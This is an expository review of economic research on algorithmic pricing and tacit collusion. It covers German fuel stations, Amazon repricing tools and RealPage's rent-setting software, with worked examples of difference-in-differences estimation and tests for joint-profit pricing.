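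Brown and MacKay's explanation is that the slower retailers knew a price cut would not work, because if a weekly retailer cuts its price on Sunday, a fast rival can undercut it within the hour and keep the customers until the following Sunday. The slow retailer does better by keeping its price high. The fast one then sets its price a little lower and takes much of the business, but doesn't need to go as low as it would if both chose at the same time. Neither retailer is punishing the other or following an understanding between them. In an October 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to these retailers and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus (the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay) by 4%.

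Brown and MacKay also consider sellers who all use automated pricing rules. A rule might set a seller's price at a fixed amount plus some fraction of its rival's price. Each seller then knows that if it cuts its price, its rival's price will fall automatically, so it has less reason to cut. Brown and MacKay prove that such rules can support prices as high as full collusion would, without any price wars.

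Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, find that one fast seller may be able to push prices above the competitive level alone. They model a firm that commits to its algorithm for several periods while its rival considers only immediate profit. The algorithmic firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and buyers can end up worse off than if the two had colluded.

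High prices can result from a statistical mistake. *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) describes sellers whose algorithms cannot see each other's prices and learn only from their own sales. Suppose a seller would lose 10% of its customers by raising its price alone, but only 3% if its rival raised its price too. If both algorithms happen to test high prices at the same time, each records a 3% loss and underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. Both then charge more. In 500 simulated markets, prices settled near the monopoly level when demand was predictable enough for each test to be informative. When demand was noisy, the tests stopped coinciding and prices stayed near the competitive level.

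Another possibility is that the competing stations bought the same product. Hansen and colleagues describe a model by Harrington in which an outside supplier designs its algorithm for several competitors and makes it less competitive than it would for a single customer. The German price records do not show who supplied each station. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies this kind of arrangement among batteries that sell electricity, and reports that direct evidence on algorithms and collusion is still scarce.

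### Amazon sellers cut their prices first

Pricing software can also intensify competition. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses an event study to track prices around the time that Amazon sellers switched on repricing tools, which adjust a seller's price automatically in response to competitors. The sellers lowered their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

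Suppliers of these tools then developed what Musolff calls resetting strategies. The software regularly raises a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. The abstract of his talk at the University of Pennsylvania's *Theory Seminar* gives the example of raising prices at night. Competitors followed in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, and prices there eventually rose by 11.4%. Undercutting then brought prices down until the next reset.

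Both studies find that the number of competitors matters, but they differ on the effect of a single seller's adoption. On Amazon, it was enough to move the market price, while in German two-station markets it made no measurable difference. Rivals also responded differently. Resetting works by getting rivals to follow price increases, and the German stations did not follow increases any faster after adoption. A monitor looking only for the German pattern would therefore miss resetting.

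An early estimate could also be misleading. A study of Amazon that ended before resetting spread would have found that the software made products cheaper. Musolff finds that the price cycles that resetting causes are still relatively rare, but his model implies that prices could rise significantly if more sellers used the strategy.

### Which explanations survive

The explanations make different predictions about where margins should rise.

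| Explanation | No rival | One of two stations adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| One seller responds faster | No change | Rise | Does not apply |
| Both sellers automate their responses | No change | Does not apply | Rise |
| Price tests happen to coincide | No change | No change | Gradual rise |
| Algorithms learn to collude | No change | No change | Gradual rise |
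| German estimates | No clear change | No change | Rise, mostly after a year |

Better forecasting cannot explain most of the increase, mainly because partial adoption had so little effect, though it may explain some of the gain at individual stations. The German estimates also count against the idea that one fast station can raise prices alone, because more than a year after one station adopted, the market's margin had probably changed by no more than about half a cent in either direction. Brown and MacKay accept that the German pattern points to collusion or to both stations automating their responses.

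Those two are much harder to separate. Both predict that stations will follow price cuts quickly. A simple rule that ties one price to another should follow increases just as quickly, and the German stations did not, but a slightly more complicated rule could treat increases and cuts differently. Coinciding price tests fit the pattern of adoption and the slow increase, but they do not explain why stations became quicker to follow cuts. The software sold to fuel stations also uses competitors' prices, which the algorithms in Hansen and colleagues' simulations had no access to.

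A change in brand policy could also explain the result. If headquarters had told every station to aim for a higher margin, margins at isolated stations should have risen too. But a policy of matching nearby rivals' prices would affect only stations that have rivals, so it could produce the same pattern as the software. Shell's price guarantee does not explain the result, but other brands may have had similar, unadvertised policies.

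Drivers pay more under any of these explanations. In the January 2021 draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Whether the stations broke the law is a separate question. Clark and Ershov note that adopting such software independently would not violate competition law in most countries.

The remedy depends on why prices are high. Hiding competitors' prices from the software would prevent it from matching price cuts, but Hansen and colleagues warn that this would not prevent the mistakes that arise when price tests coincide. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish a rival's price cut. This could catch an algorithm that has learned to collude, but not one that overcharges because it misestimates how customers respond to prices.

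## Known adoption dates: rents and occupancy under pricing software

For American apartments, researchers have both adoption dates for pricing software and occupancy rates, whereas the German fuel records include neither adoption dates nor sales volumes. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected adoption dates from public documents and matched them with rents and occupancy rates at tens of thousands of buildings. Occupancy helps explain why a rent is higher. A landlord may charge more because demand for the building is high, in which case it will be full, or because the landlord faces less competition, in which case some apartments will stand empty.

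### How the software recommends rents

RealPage's YieldStar forecasts supply and demand for each type of apartment in a building, estimates how many tenants a higher rent would drive away, and calculates a rent for each apartment. The property manager sees the recommendation on a dashboard and can accept or review it. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations. Until 2017 YieldStar's main rival was Lease Rent Options (LRO), from the Rainmaker Group. The two had similar market shares, and a third supplier, Yardi, had about 1% of the apartments in the data.

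RealPage states that its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. But it also uses pooled, anonymized rents from other sources to estimate the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a building loses for each 1% rise in rent. Suppose a building would lose 3% of its tenants, mostly to the building across the road, if it alone raised its rent by 1%. If both buildings raised their rents by 1%, each might lose only 1%. Software that uses the 3% figure will recommend a competitive rent, while software that uses the 1% figure will recommend the rent that earns the two buildings the most in total. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithm, so they could not check which elasticity it uses.

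### Dating adoption from documents

Management companies usually decide whether to buy the software, so Calder-Wang and Kim looked for the year in which each company adopted it. Their main source was archived versions of a website that listed adopters based on surveys at an apartment-industry conference between 2008 and 2011. They added press releases in which RealPage and Rainmaker announced new customers, and searched for announcements by the management companies. They dated adoption by Greystar, the largest manager, to 2010. The researchers counted every building a company managed as an adopter from the company's adoption year on. This seems reasonable, since RealPage reported a renewal rate of 96.5% in 2019.

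Unlike the German dates, these adoption dates do not depend on how the adopters set their prices. Calder-Wang and Kim counted 2.42 million apartments using RealPage's products in 2019 in the cities they studied, and RealPage's disclosures imply about 2.55 million. This check does not show whether they gave each company the right adoption year.

The rents and occupancy rates come from REIS, a commercial database built from surveys of owners and managers. It covers 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, with one record per building per year. In 2019 it contained 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. Adopters ran 9,138 of these buildings (about 25%), which held 34% of the apartments. Adoption grew fastest around the financial crisis, rising from 2% of buildings in 2007 to 17% in 2011.

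The adopters' buildings date from 1995 on average, compared with 1980 for the others, and 68% are in the top quality class, compared with 35%. They also have slightly lower occupancy. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared changes over time within 200 market segments. Each segment contains the buildings in one metropolitan area whose initial rents were in the same quartile for that area.

### When earlier adopters serve as the comparison group

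Companies adopted the software in different years, which can bias the usual regression with a term for each building and a term for each year (two-way fixed effects). Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that this regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of these compare new adopters with buildings that adopted earlier. If the software's effect on the earlier adopters is still growing, their rents do not show how the new adopters' rents would have changed without it.

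Here are invented monthly rents for three groups of equal size. Without the software, every rent would have stayed at $1,000. The software adds $20 in its first year of use and $60 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (from year 2) | $1,000 | $1,020 | $1,060 |
| Late adopters (from year 3) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| Never-adopters | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

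In year 3 the late adopters' rents rise by $20 and the early adopters' rents rise by $40. Subtracting the early adopters' increase from the late adopters' gives −$20, which wrongly suggests that adoption lowered rents. Economists call this a forbidden comparison, and *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) identifies the same one in a similar three-group example. On the whole table, the two-way regression gives an effect of $20, although the true average over the adopters' years of use is $33. Without the never-adopters, the regression gives exactly zero.

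Forbidden comparisons can carry considerable weight in real data. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) breaks down an estimate of the effect of American minimum-wage increases. About 20% of the weight came from comparisons that used states with earlier increases as controls. Those comparisons averaged −0.006, while comparisons with untreated states averaged +0.006.

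Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, solve the problem by estimating a separate effect for each cohort, meaning the buildings that adopted in the same year. For the cohort that adopted in year g, the effect in year t is

ATT(g, t) = (cohort's change from year g − 1 to year t) − (never-adopters' change over the same years)

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. For the early adopters in year 3, the formula gives (1,060 − 1,000) − (1,000 − 1,000) = $60. For the late adopters it gives $20, and both answers are correct. Researchers can average the results by calendar year, which gives $20 in year 2 and $40 in year 3. The comparison group can also include units that have not adopted yet, but never those that already have (Callaway and Sant'Anna, *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, 2025).

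Averaging by calendar year suits the rental market because the software's effect may depend on the state of the economy. The method still assumes parallel trends.

### Lower rents in the recession, higher rents in the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used the 2008 financial crisis, which their panel covers, to test two ways the software might change rents. One is responsive pricing. When demand falls, a landlord without software may be slow to notice and keep charging last year's rent, which leaves apartments empty, while an adopter cuts its rent and fills its apartments. When demand recovers, the slow landlord charges too little, while the adopter raises its rent and accepts a few vacancies. The other is coordination, in which adopters' rents maximize their combined profit, whether or not anyone agreed to this.

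| Prediction for adopters, relative to non-adopters | Recession | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive pricing | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Coordination | Same or higher rents, emptier buildings | Same or higher rents, emptier buildings |

The predictions differ only in a recession, when lower rents and fuller buildings would be evidence of responsive pricing. Higher rents in a recovery would fit either explanation.

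The comparison could also miss coordination completely. If adopters raise their rents together, non-adopters can raise theirs to just below that level and still fill their buildings. The simplest model of coordination in Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference predicts that the two groups charge equal rents. Because of this interference, difference-in-differences would show no effect on rents even though every tenant paid more.

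The table gives the estimates for the recession and the recovery, with standard errors in brackets. The first two columns of results use the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, with never-adopters as the comparison group. The last two use an instrumental variable.

| Year | Rent (%) | Occupancy (points) | Rent, with instrument (%) | Occupancy, with instrument (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9 (1.0) | +0.3 (0.4) | −2.0 (1.5) | −1.7 (1.0) |
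| 2009 | −3.8 (1.7) | +0.4 (0.4) | −17.3 (3.8) | −0.5 (0.8) |
| 2010 | −0.7 (0.6) | −0.2 (0.2) | −7.3 (1.6) | −0.7 (0.4) |
| 2014 | +1.8 (0.5) | −0.6 (0.2) | +0.6 (0.6) | −0.8 (0.3) |
| 2015 | +2.7 (0.5) | −0.7 (0.2) | +3.6 (0.7) | −1.0 (0.3) |
| 2016 | +2.5 (0.5) | −0.6 (0.3) | +3.9 (0.7) | −0.9 (0.3) |

At the panel's average asking rent of $1,374 a month, the software lowered rents by about $50 in 2009 and raised them by about $37 in 2015. The standard errors account for one company's decision affecting all its buildings. The January 2021 draft of the German study did not make the equivalent adjustment for fuel brands.

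Calder-Wang and Kim describe the results as strong evidence of responsive pricing. But the evidence from the recession comes mainly from rents in 2009. The estimates without the instrument show no significant fall in rents in 2008 or 2010, and the gains in occupancy are smaller than their standard errors. The two-way regression does find a significant occupancy gain of 0.3 points in 2009. Its rent estimates, −3.6% for 2009 and +2.6% for 2015, are close to those in the table, so forbidden comparisons seem to have introduced little bias here. Three-quarters of the buildings never adopted the software, which left plenty of valid comparisons.

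The database records asking rents, which makes the 2009 result harder to interpret. A landlord can offer a free month instead of lowering the asking rent, a discount of about 8% on a 12-month lease. If non-adopters offered free months more often during the recession, tenants in the two groups may have paid similar amounts.

The instrument is meant to correct for selection. For each building, it measures how widely other companies had adopted the software in the other cities where the building's manager operates. A manager operating in cities where the software is common is more likely to buy it, for reasons that should have little to do with any one building. The instrument predicts adoption well, but the estimate for 2009 is more than four times as large as the estimate without it, and occupancy appears to fall in the recession. A 17% cut in rent that attracts no extra tenants is hard to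 explain as responsive pricing. Managers with much of their business in Seattle, Charlotte or Austin, where adoption was high, may have differed in ways that affected their rents during the crisis.

Two other patterns support the responsive-pricing explanation. Adopters' rents fell further relative to non-adopters' in cities where unemployment rose more and where incomes and house prices did worse. Also, companies that adopted in 2008 or 2009 charged less than non-adopters in the years just after adoption, while those that adopted in 2010 or 2011 charged more from the start. As with Amazon's repricing tools, an evaluation that ended early would have suggested that the software was good for customers.

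### More users in the neighbourhood

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing adopters in neighbourhoods where many other buildings used the software with adopters in neighbourhoods where few did. Under responsive pricing, an adopter's rent and occupancy should both rise or both fall as its neighbours adopt. In a recession, for example, a neighbour that charges too much loses tenants to the adopter. Once that neighbour gets the software and cuts its rent, the adopter has to charge less and still loses some tenants. Under coordination, each new user leaves tenants with fewer independent landlords, so adopters' rents rise and their occupancy falls.

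The researchers measured each product's local share as its share of apartments in a census tract, a small area that typically has a few thousand residents. Their regression includes a term for each building and a term for each market segment in each year, so the estimates come from tracts where use of the software grew faster than elsewhere in the same segment. The table shows what happened when a product's local share rose by 10 percentage points.

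| | Same software | Rival software |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at YieldStar buildings (%) | +0.41 (0.15) | −0.03 (0.14) |
| Occupancy at YieldStar buildings (points) | −0.37 (0.08) | +0.15 (0.18) |
| Rent at LRO buildings (%) | +0.74 (0.18) | +0.11 (0.15) |
| Occupancy at LRO buildings (points) | −0.52 (0.14) | +0.13 (0.09) |

Rents rose and occupancy fell as more neighbours used the same software, but neighbours' use of the rival software made no clear difference. Responsive pricing alone cannot explain this. A simple increase in demand cannot explain it either, because it would have raised both rents and occupancy.

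The results are weaker in some other versions of the analysis, though less so for LRO than for YieldStar. When penetration is measured by ZIP code, which usually covers a larger area than a tract, the effect on YieldStar rents falls to 0.24% and is no longer significant. In this version, the rival software also has significant effects on occupancy, negative at YieldStar buildings and positive at LRO buildings, which neither explanation predicts. YieldStar's effect on rents also loses significance when tracts are compared only within the same submarket, one of the 666 districts into which REIS divides the cities.

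Higher costs, like coordination, could raise rents and lower occupancy. Suppose the owner of a 100-apartment building can let 95 apartments at $1,500 a month and loses one tenant for every $10 added to the rent. If each occupied apartment costs $550 a month in repairs, cleaning and staff time, the most profitable rent is $1,500. If that cost rises to $590, the most profitable rent becomes $1,520, and the owner lets 93 apartments. If costs rose fastest in the tracts where adoption grew fastest, their effect would appear in the regression as an effect of the software.

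Calder-Wang and Kim think it unlikely that one building's costs depend on whether its neighbours adopt, but accept that they cannot rule it out. The results for rival software are some evidence against the cost explanation, because a rise in local costs should affect a YieldStar building whichever product its neighbours use.

They also do not rule out that the neighbours have the same manager. The data assign software by company, so two buildings with the same manager always count as users of the same product. The same-software share therefore partly measures how much of the neighbourhood one company runs, and a company can coordinate its own buildings without software. Calder-Wang and Kim used a model of rental demand to separate conduct from cost. Their results favour joint profit maximization among users of the same software, and they estimate the extra markup at about $25 a month.

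### RealPage's purchase of its main rival

In December 2017 RealPage bought LRO. If users of the same software coordinate, combining the two groups of users should raise rents, and for a given combined share, the increase should be largest where the two products had similar shares. Calder-Wang and Kim measured the change in concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares, and treated all buildings on one product as if they had a single owner. Where each product had 20% of the market, the purchase raised the index by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points. Where YieldStar had 35% and LRO 5%, the combined share was also 40%, but the index rose by only 350 points.

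Across 666 submarkets, the researchers found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. They estimated that an 800-point increase changed average rents by −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to +0.2%. If the purchase had immediately doubled each building's same-software share from 20% to 40%, the tract estimates above would imply an increase of about 1% at adopters' buildings. Averaged over the whole submarket, that would be roughly 0.4%, which is above the confidence interval.

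Users of the same software may not have been coordinating, in which case it made no difference how many of them there were. Or the purchase may have changed who owned LRO but not how it worked. The second explanation is more convincing, and it means that the purchase was a poor test of coordination. RealPage stated in 2024 that LRO and YieldStar had no access to each other's databases. It was defending lawsuits and had a reason to say so, but the Department of Justice, which sued the company that August, also described the products as separate. LRO still had about 1.5 million apartments in 2023, as many as in 2017, so its customers had not moved to YieldStar in large numbers.

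According to the Department's complaint, LRO needs less private data from competitors than YieldStar does. If sharing such data were the main reason for higher rents, the effect should be larger at YieldStar buildings. In the tract results, the estimated effect is larger for LRO, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Backfilled managers and annual snapshots

REIS lists only the company that managed each building in 2019. If Greystar took over a building in 2017, it appears in the data as an adopter from 2010, when Greystar adopted the software. Like Assad and colleagues, Calder-Wang and Kim argue that such errors make their estimates a lower bound.

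When adoption dates are wrong, the estimate is not necessarily a lower bound. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu, 2025) shows that wrong dates can shrink or inflate a two-way estimate, even if the effect is the same for every unit. The argument for a lower bound also assumes that the misdated buildings would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, but takeovers are not random. A large manager might take over a neglected building whose rent had dropped in the recession, renovate it and charge more in the recovery. The data would then show an adopter with low rents in 2009 and high rents in 2015, which looks like responsive pricing even if the building had no software in 2009.

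With one record a year, the researchers also could not measure how quickly buildings responded to each other's rents, which the German study could do for fuel prices. The timing estimates require a record of each building from before adoption, so they cover only buildings constructed before 2005, although adopters tend to run newer buildings.

### Rent growth and race

None of these estimates show which tenants paid more. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) looks at rent growth between 2019 and 2023 in ten metropolitan areas. For each census tract, Ranade calculated the share of rented homes owned by five large real estate investment trusts, companies that own property on behalf of shareholders. Ranade chose these five because, according to the paper, the Department of Justice named them in its complaint.

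Within the same metropolitan area, Ranade found that a higher share of trust-owned apartments was associated with faster rent growth in tracts where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and with slower growth in other tracts. The paper reports a difference of 5.9 percentage points (p = 0.039), but this is for a one-unit increase in log(1 + share), which would take a tract from no trust-owned apartments to 1.7 for every rented home. If the share rose from 20% to 40%, the difference would be about 0.9 points by the same coefficient.

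The result is also fragile. Only 44 of the 583 tracts in the regression had a Black or Hispanic majority, and the difference is not significant at the 5% level if the cut-off is 40% or 60% instead of 50%. Across all tracts, rents grew faster where the share was higher, but this relationship reversed when Ranade compared tracts only within the same metropolitan area.

Above all, Ranade measured who owned the apartments, not what software the owners used. Calder-Wang and Kim report that all five trusts adopted the software between 2006 and 2008, so the trusts had been using it for over a decade when Ranade's study period began. The share also excludes buildings that Greystar and other adopters managed for other owners. A direct test would match Calder-Wang and Kim's building-level adoption dates with census data on nearby residents.

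## Testing for coordinated pricing with a model of rental demand

Adopters' rents rose and their occupancy fell as more of their neighbours adopted the same software. Coordination would have this effect, but so would rising costs, which rent records don't include. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't identify coordination either, because during a recovery, software that only responds to demand would also raise adopters' rents and lower their occupancy relative to non-adopters.

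Calder-Wang and Kim therefore inferred landlords' costs from rents and tenants' behaviour. If researchers know how many tenants a building loses when it raises its rent, and where those tenants go, they can calculate the most profitable markup under any pricing rule. Subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives the landlord's cost if it followed the rule. Each rule implies different costs, so the researchers can check which are more plausible.

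### From demand to markups and costs

When a landlord charges the most profitable rent,

(p − c) ÷ p = 1 ÷ ε

Here p is the rent, c is the cost of letting one more apartment, and ε is the elasticity of demand. Landlords who maximize their joint profit ignore tenants who only move between their buildings, so their ε is smaller and their markup is larger.

Suppose two identical buildings face each other across a road, each with 90 tenants paying $1,500 a month. If only one building raises its rent by $100, it loses 20 tenants, five of whom move to the other building. For each extra dollar of rent, it therefore loses 0.2 tenants and the other building gains 0.05.

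An extra dollar of rent brings in $90 and costs the landlord the markup on 0.2 tenants. At the most profitable rent these amounts are equal, so a landlord maximizing its own profit has a markup of 90 ÷ 0.2 = $450. Together, the two buildings lose only 0.15 tenants, so the markup that maximizes their joint profit is 90 ÷ 0.15 = $600. The same $1,500 rent therefore implies a cost of $1,050 if the landlords compete and $900 if they coordinate.

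Calder-Wang and Kim also allow for partial coordination. In their model, τ (tau) is the weight that each landlord puts on the profits of other buildings that use the same software, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as its own profits). In the example, the markup is 90 ÷ (0.2 − 0.05τ), so it is $514 when τ is 0.5.

### Estimating demand in ten cities

The real calculation needs these responses for thousands of buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated them for 11,613 buildings in ten cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle, from 2009 to 2019. In their model, a household chooses among the types of apartment in its submarket or rents somewhere outside the REIS database. The value to household i of apartment type j in year t is

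u_ijt = α_i p_jt + β_i X_jt + ξ_jt + e_ijt

The coefficient α_i measures how much the household dislikes paying rent, and it varies with income. X_jt contains features such as the number of bedrooms and the building's age, which matter more to some households than to others. ξ_jt is appeal that the records do not capture, and e_ijt is the household's individual taste. The researchers chose the coefficients so that the model reproduced each apartment type's market share and patterns in census surveys, such as larger households renting more bedrooms.

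Changes in a building's appeal that the data don't record can distort the estimates. If a park opens next to a building, the building's rent and popularity both rise, so tenants appear not to mind paying more. Calder-Wang and Kim addressed this by using the similarity of rival buildings as an instrument. A building with many close substitutes has to charge less, and the researchers assume that having close substitutes is unrelated to recent changes in the building's own appeal.

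They estimate that a building loses 3.26% of its tenants on average (median 3.00%) if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If every building in the database raised its rent by 1%, the buildings would lose about 1.30% of their tenants. About 79% of the households that leave a building rent outside the database, which limits how much landlords in the database could gain by coordinating.

### How the pairwise test works

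The test comes from *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021). It needs excluded instruments, which are variables that affect a building's markup but are unrelated to its costs. The costs implied by the correct pricing rule should be unrelated to these instruments, whereas a wrong rule leaves part of the markup in the cost estimates, which then move with the instruments.

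The invented example shows how if we add a third building with the same software and the same true cost of $900, but too far from any other building that uses it for tenants to move between them. The third building also has 90 tenants and loses 0.2 tenants for each extra dollar of rent. Coordination does not change its markup, which is $450 under either rule.

| | Rent | Implied cost, own-profit rule | Implied cost, joint-profit rule |
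|---|---|---|---|
| Another user across the road | $1,500 | $1,050 | $900 |
| No other user nearby | $1,350 | $900 | $900 |

Unlike the joint-profit rule, the own-profit rule requires assuming that an apartment happens to cost $150 more to supply when the building across the road has the same software.

In the real test, the researchers first remove the part of each implied cost that they can explain by the building's features and its occupancy. What remains is the cost shock. They then use the instruments to predict the gap between the two markups, and multiply each building's shock by its predicted gap. For each rule,

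Q = (average of cost shock × predicted markup gap)²

A correct rule should give a Q close to zero. In the example, the shocks under the own-profit rule are +$75 and −$75, and the markup gaps are $150 and zero. The average product is 5,625, compared with zero under the joint-profit rule. The test statistic is

T = (Q for own profit − Q for joint profit) ÷ standard error

A T above 1.96 favours joint-profit pricing, and a T below −1.96 favours own-profit pricing. If T is between these values, the data cannot distinguish the two rules. Backus and colleagues call the winning rule "preferred" rather than "true" because both rules are probably wrong in some respects.

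The test does not always find coordination. Backus and colleagues applied it to the American breakfast cereal market to examine the theory that companies with the same large shareholders compete less. A model in which each company maximizes only its own profit fitted the data better. But when they replaced their flexible formulas with simple linear ones, the result depended on which instruments they used.

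For apartments, the instruments again come from the characteristics of rival buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim have to assume that these characteristics are unrelated to unexplained changes in a building's costs. If repair and cleaning wages rose fastest in districts full of similar new buildings, the effect of those wages could look like coordination in the test. The model still depends on an assumption about costs, though one that is easier to defend than the assumption that costs are unrelated to neighbours' adoption.

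### Coordination within each product, but not between them

The table gives T for the test of full coordination against no coordination. The last column repeats the test after treating all buildings with the same manager as a single business.

| Landlords tested | Years | T | T, allowing for shared managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 | 2.21 |
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
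| Users of either product after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| YieldStar users with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 | – |

Before the merger, joint-profit pricing fits better than own-profit pricing among the users of each product. The text of the paper gives slightly higher values, 2.93 for YieldStar and 2.67 for LRO, but they support the same conclusion. Shared management, which the neighbourhood comparison had not ruled out, does not explain the result. It could have explained little anyway, because no company manages a large part of any of the ten cities. In Seattle, the concentration index is 287 when calculated by manager and 2,796 when calculated by software.

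The margin is not large. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the standard errors by redrawing the sample of management companies 50 times. A standard error estimated from so few draws is typically off by about 10%, so the LRO result could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.5.

For the merged company, the test cannot distinguish full coordination from none, but it favours partial coordination over none for every τ from 0.1 to 0.8. Partial coordination is plausible if each product's users coordinated among themselves while RealPage ran the two products separately. Before the merger, no tested level of coordination between YieldStar and LRO users gives a significant result, although the weakest comes close at 1.92.

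T measures how clearly the data separate two rules, not how much landlords coordinate. For LRO, T is higher at a τ of 0.1 than at full coordination, but that does not make 0.1 the better estimate.

### From $25 to $70 a month

Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the value of coordination by subtracting each building's own-profit markup from its joint-profit markup. In 2019 the difference averaged $24.90 a month, or 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities. The middle half of cases fell between $9 and $36. If RealPage had brought all users of its two products into full coordination, the average would have been $53.

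RealPage's disclosures imply that about 4.2 million apartments used its software in 2023. At $24.90 per apartment each month, the extra markup comes to $105 million a month, or $1.25 billion a year. The paper reports about $1.5 billion a year, which would require a markup of nearly $30 per apartment each month. Both totals also apply a 2019 average from ten cities to the whole country in 2023.

The researchers think their estimate is probably a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when adopters do. But the gap between markups can differ from the amount rents would fall without coordination. In the two-building example, the gap is $150. If demand is linear and both buildings have room, ending coordination would lower the rent by only $86, because the buildings would gain tenants and a fuller building has a higher own-profit markup. The $25 estimate could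 be too high or too low, depending on the shape of real demand and how other landlords respond.

The figure also leaves out any benefit from better forecasting. According to the model, landlords without the software set markups 49% too high to maximize their own profit in 2009–2011 and 29% too low in 2016–2019. In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings had adopted the software, responsive pricing lowered adopters' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both responsive pricing and coordination were raising rents there.

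In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published a much larger estimate. It put the cost of coordination at $70 a month for each apartment using RealPage's software, or 4% of rent, and at $3.8 billion in total for 2023. In six large metropolitan areas, the monthly cost exceeded $100 per apartment. The CEA assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research, and calculated the cost without testing for coordination itself.

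The calculation uses two elasticities from an earlier version of their paper, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. The CEA assumed that the elasticity for a group of software users lies on a straight line between the two. Ignoring the minus signs, if a share s of a city's apartments uses the software,

ε for the group = 4.79 − s × (4.79 − 1.93)

For example, in a city where the average rent is $1,750 and 22% of apartments use the same product, the group's elasticity is 4.16, which implies a markup of $421 and a cost of $1,329. With the same cost and an elasticity of 4.79, a competing landlord would charge $1,680. The difference is $70, the same as the national average. The actual estimate comes from repeating this calculation for each metropolitan area, with separate shares for the two products.

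Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised their elasticities. The table shows what the CEA's method gives for the same invented city with different inputs.

| Elasticity for one building | Elasticity for all apartments | Cost of coordination per month |
|---|---|---|
| 4.79 | 1.93 | $70 |
| 3.00 | 1.30 | $125 |
| 3.00 | 2.37 | $42 |

The second row uses the new medians. The third replaces the 1.30 with a figure based on where tenants go. If 79% of tenants who leave a building also leave the database, the elasticity for all the buildings should be roughly 3.00 × 0.79 = 2.37. The estimates need not match exactly, because they are averages over very different buildings and cities. But the choice of estimate changes the answer by a factor of three, so the $70 is a rough guide at best. The $25 is more credible because it uses each building's own substitutes, though it depends on the same demand model.

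### Better information without coordination

Landlords with better information may charge more even if each is maximizing its own profit. If pooled data from other buildings help a landlord match its rent to demand, tenants who sign leases in months of strong demand would pay more. Average rents might then rise or fall, depending on the shape of demand.

The pairwise test does not model what each landlord knows. Its two rules differ only in whose profit the landlord maximizes, so a landlord who has learned more about demand could look like one who has stopped competing. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. It calculates the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents, whatever landlords know, as long as each maximizes its own profit in the current period. If no plausible cost falls within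 that range, better information cannot explain the rents, and landlords must be keeping them up because they expect rivals to punish a price cut.

This work is preliminary and gives no numerical results. It is notable mainly because two of its four authors are Calder-Wang and Kim, who found evidence of joint-profit pricing but still consider it an open question whether information alone could explain the higher rents.

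### Full buildings and the gain from coordination

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that coordination is worth little when buildings are nearly full. In the two-building example, 20 tenants leave the first building after a $100 increase, and five of them move to the building across the road. If that building is full and all five stay where they are, the first building loses only 15 tenants, the same as the two buildings' combined loss when the five can move. The markup that maximizes its own profit is then $600, the same as under coordination.

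The model simulates tenants who arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave. Landlords set rents in one of three ways: based on their own occupancy, based on everyone's occupancy, or to maximize joint profit. As occupancy rises, the gain from maximizing joint profit shrinks. Sharing occupancy data lowers rents, because each landlord cuts its rent when it sees that a rival has empty apartments.

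*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, a shorter article by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, applies this to American apartments, which were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. They accept an increase of about 1.5% as the best published estimate and use the capacity argument to explain why it is so far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They dispute how serious the harm is more than the evidence for it.

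The capacity effect is probably weaker in a large city than in a market with only a few buildings. If 20 nearby buildings have 100 apartments each and are 94.3% full, they have 114 empty apartments between them, enough to house the tenants who leave any one building after a modest rent increase. Occupancy also depends partly on the rents that landlords choose. The finding that occupancy fell as more neighbours used the same software does not fit the prediction that shared data lowers rents.

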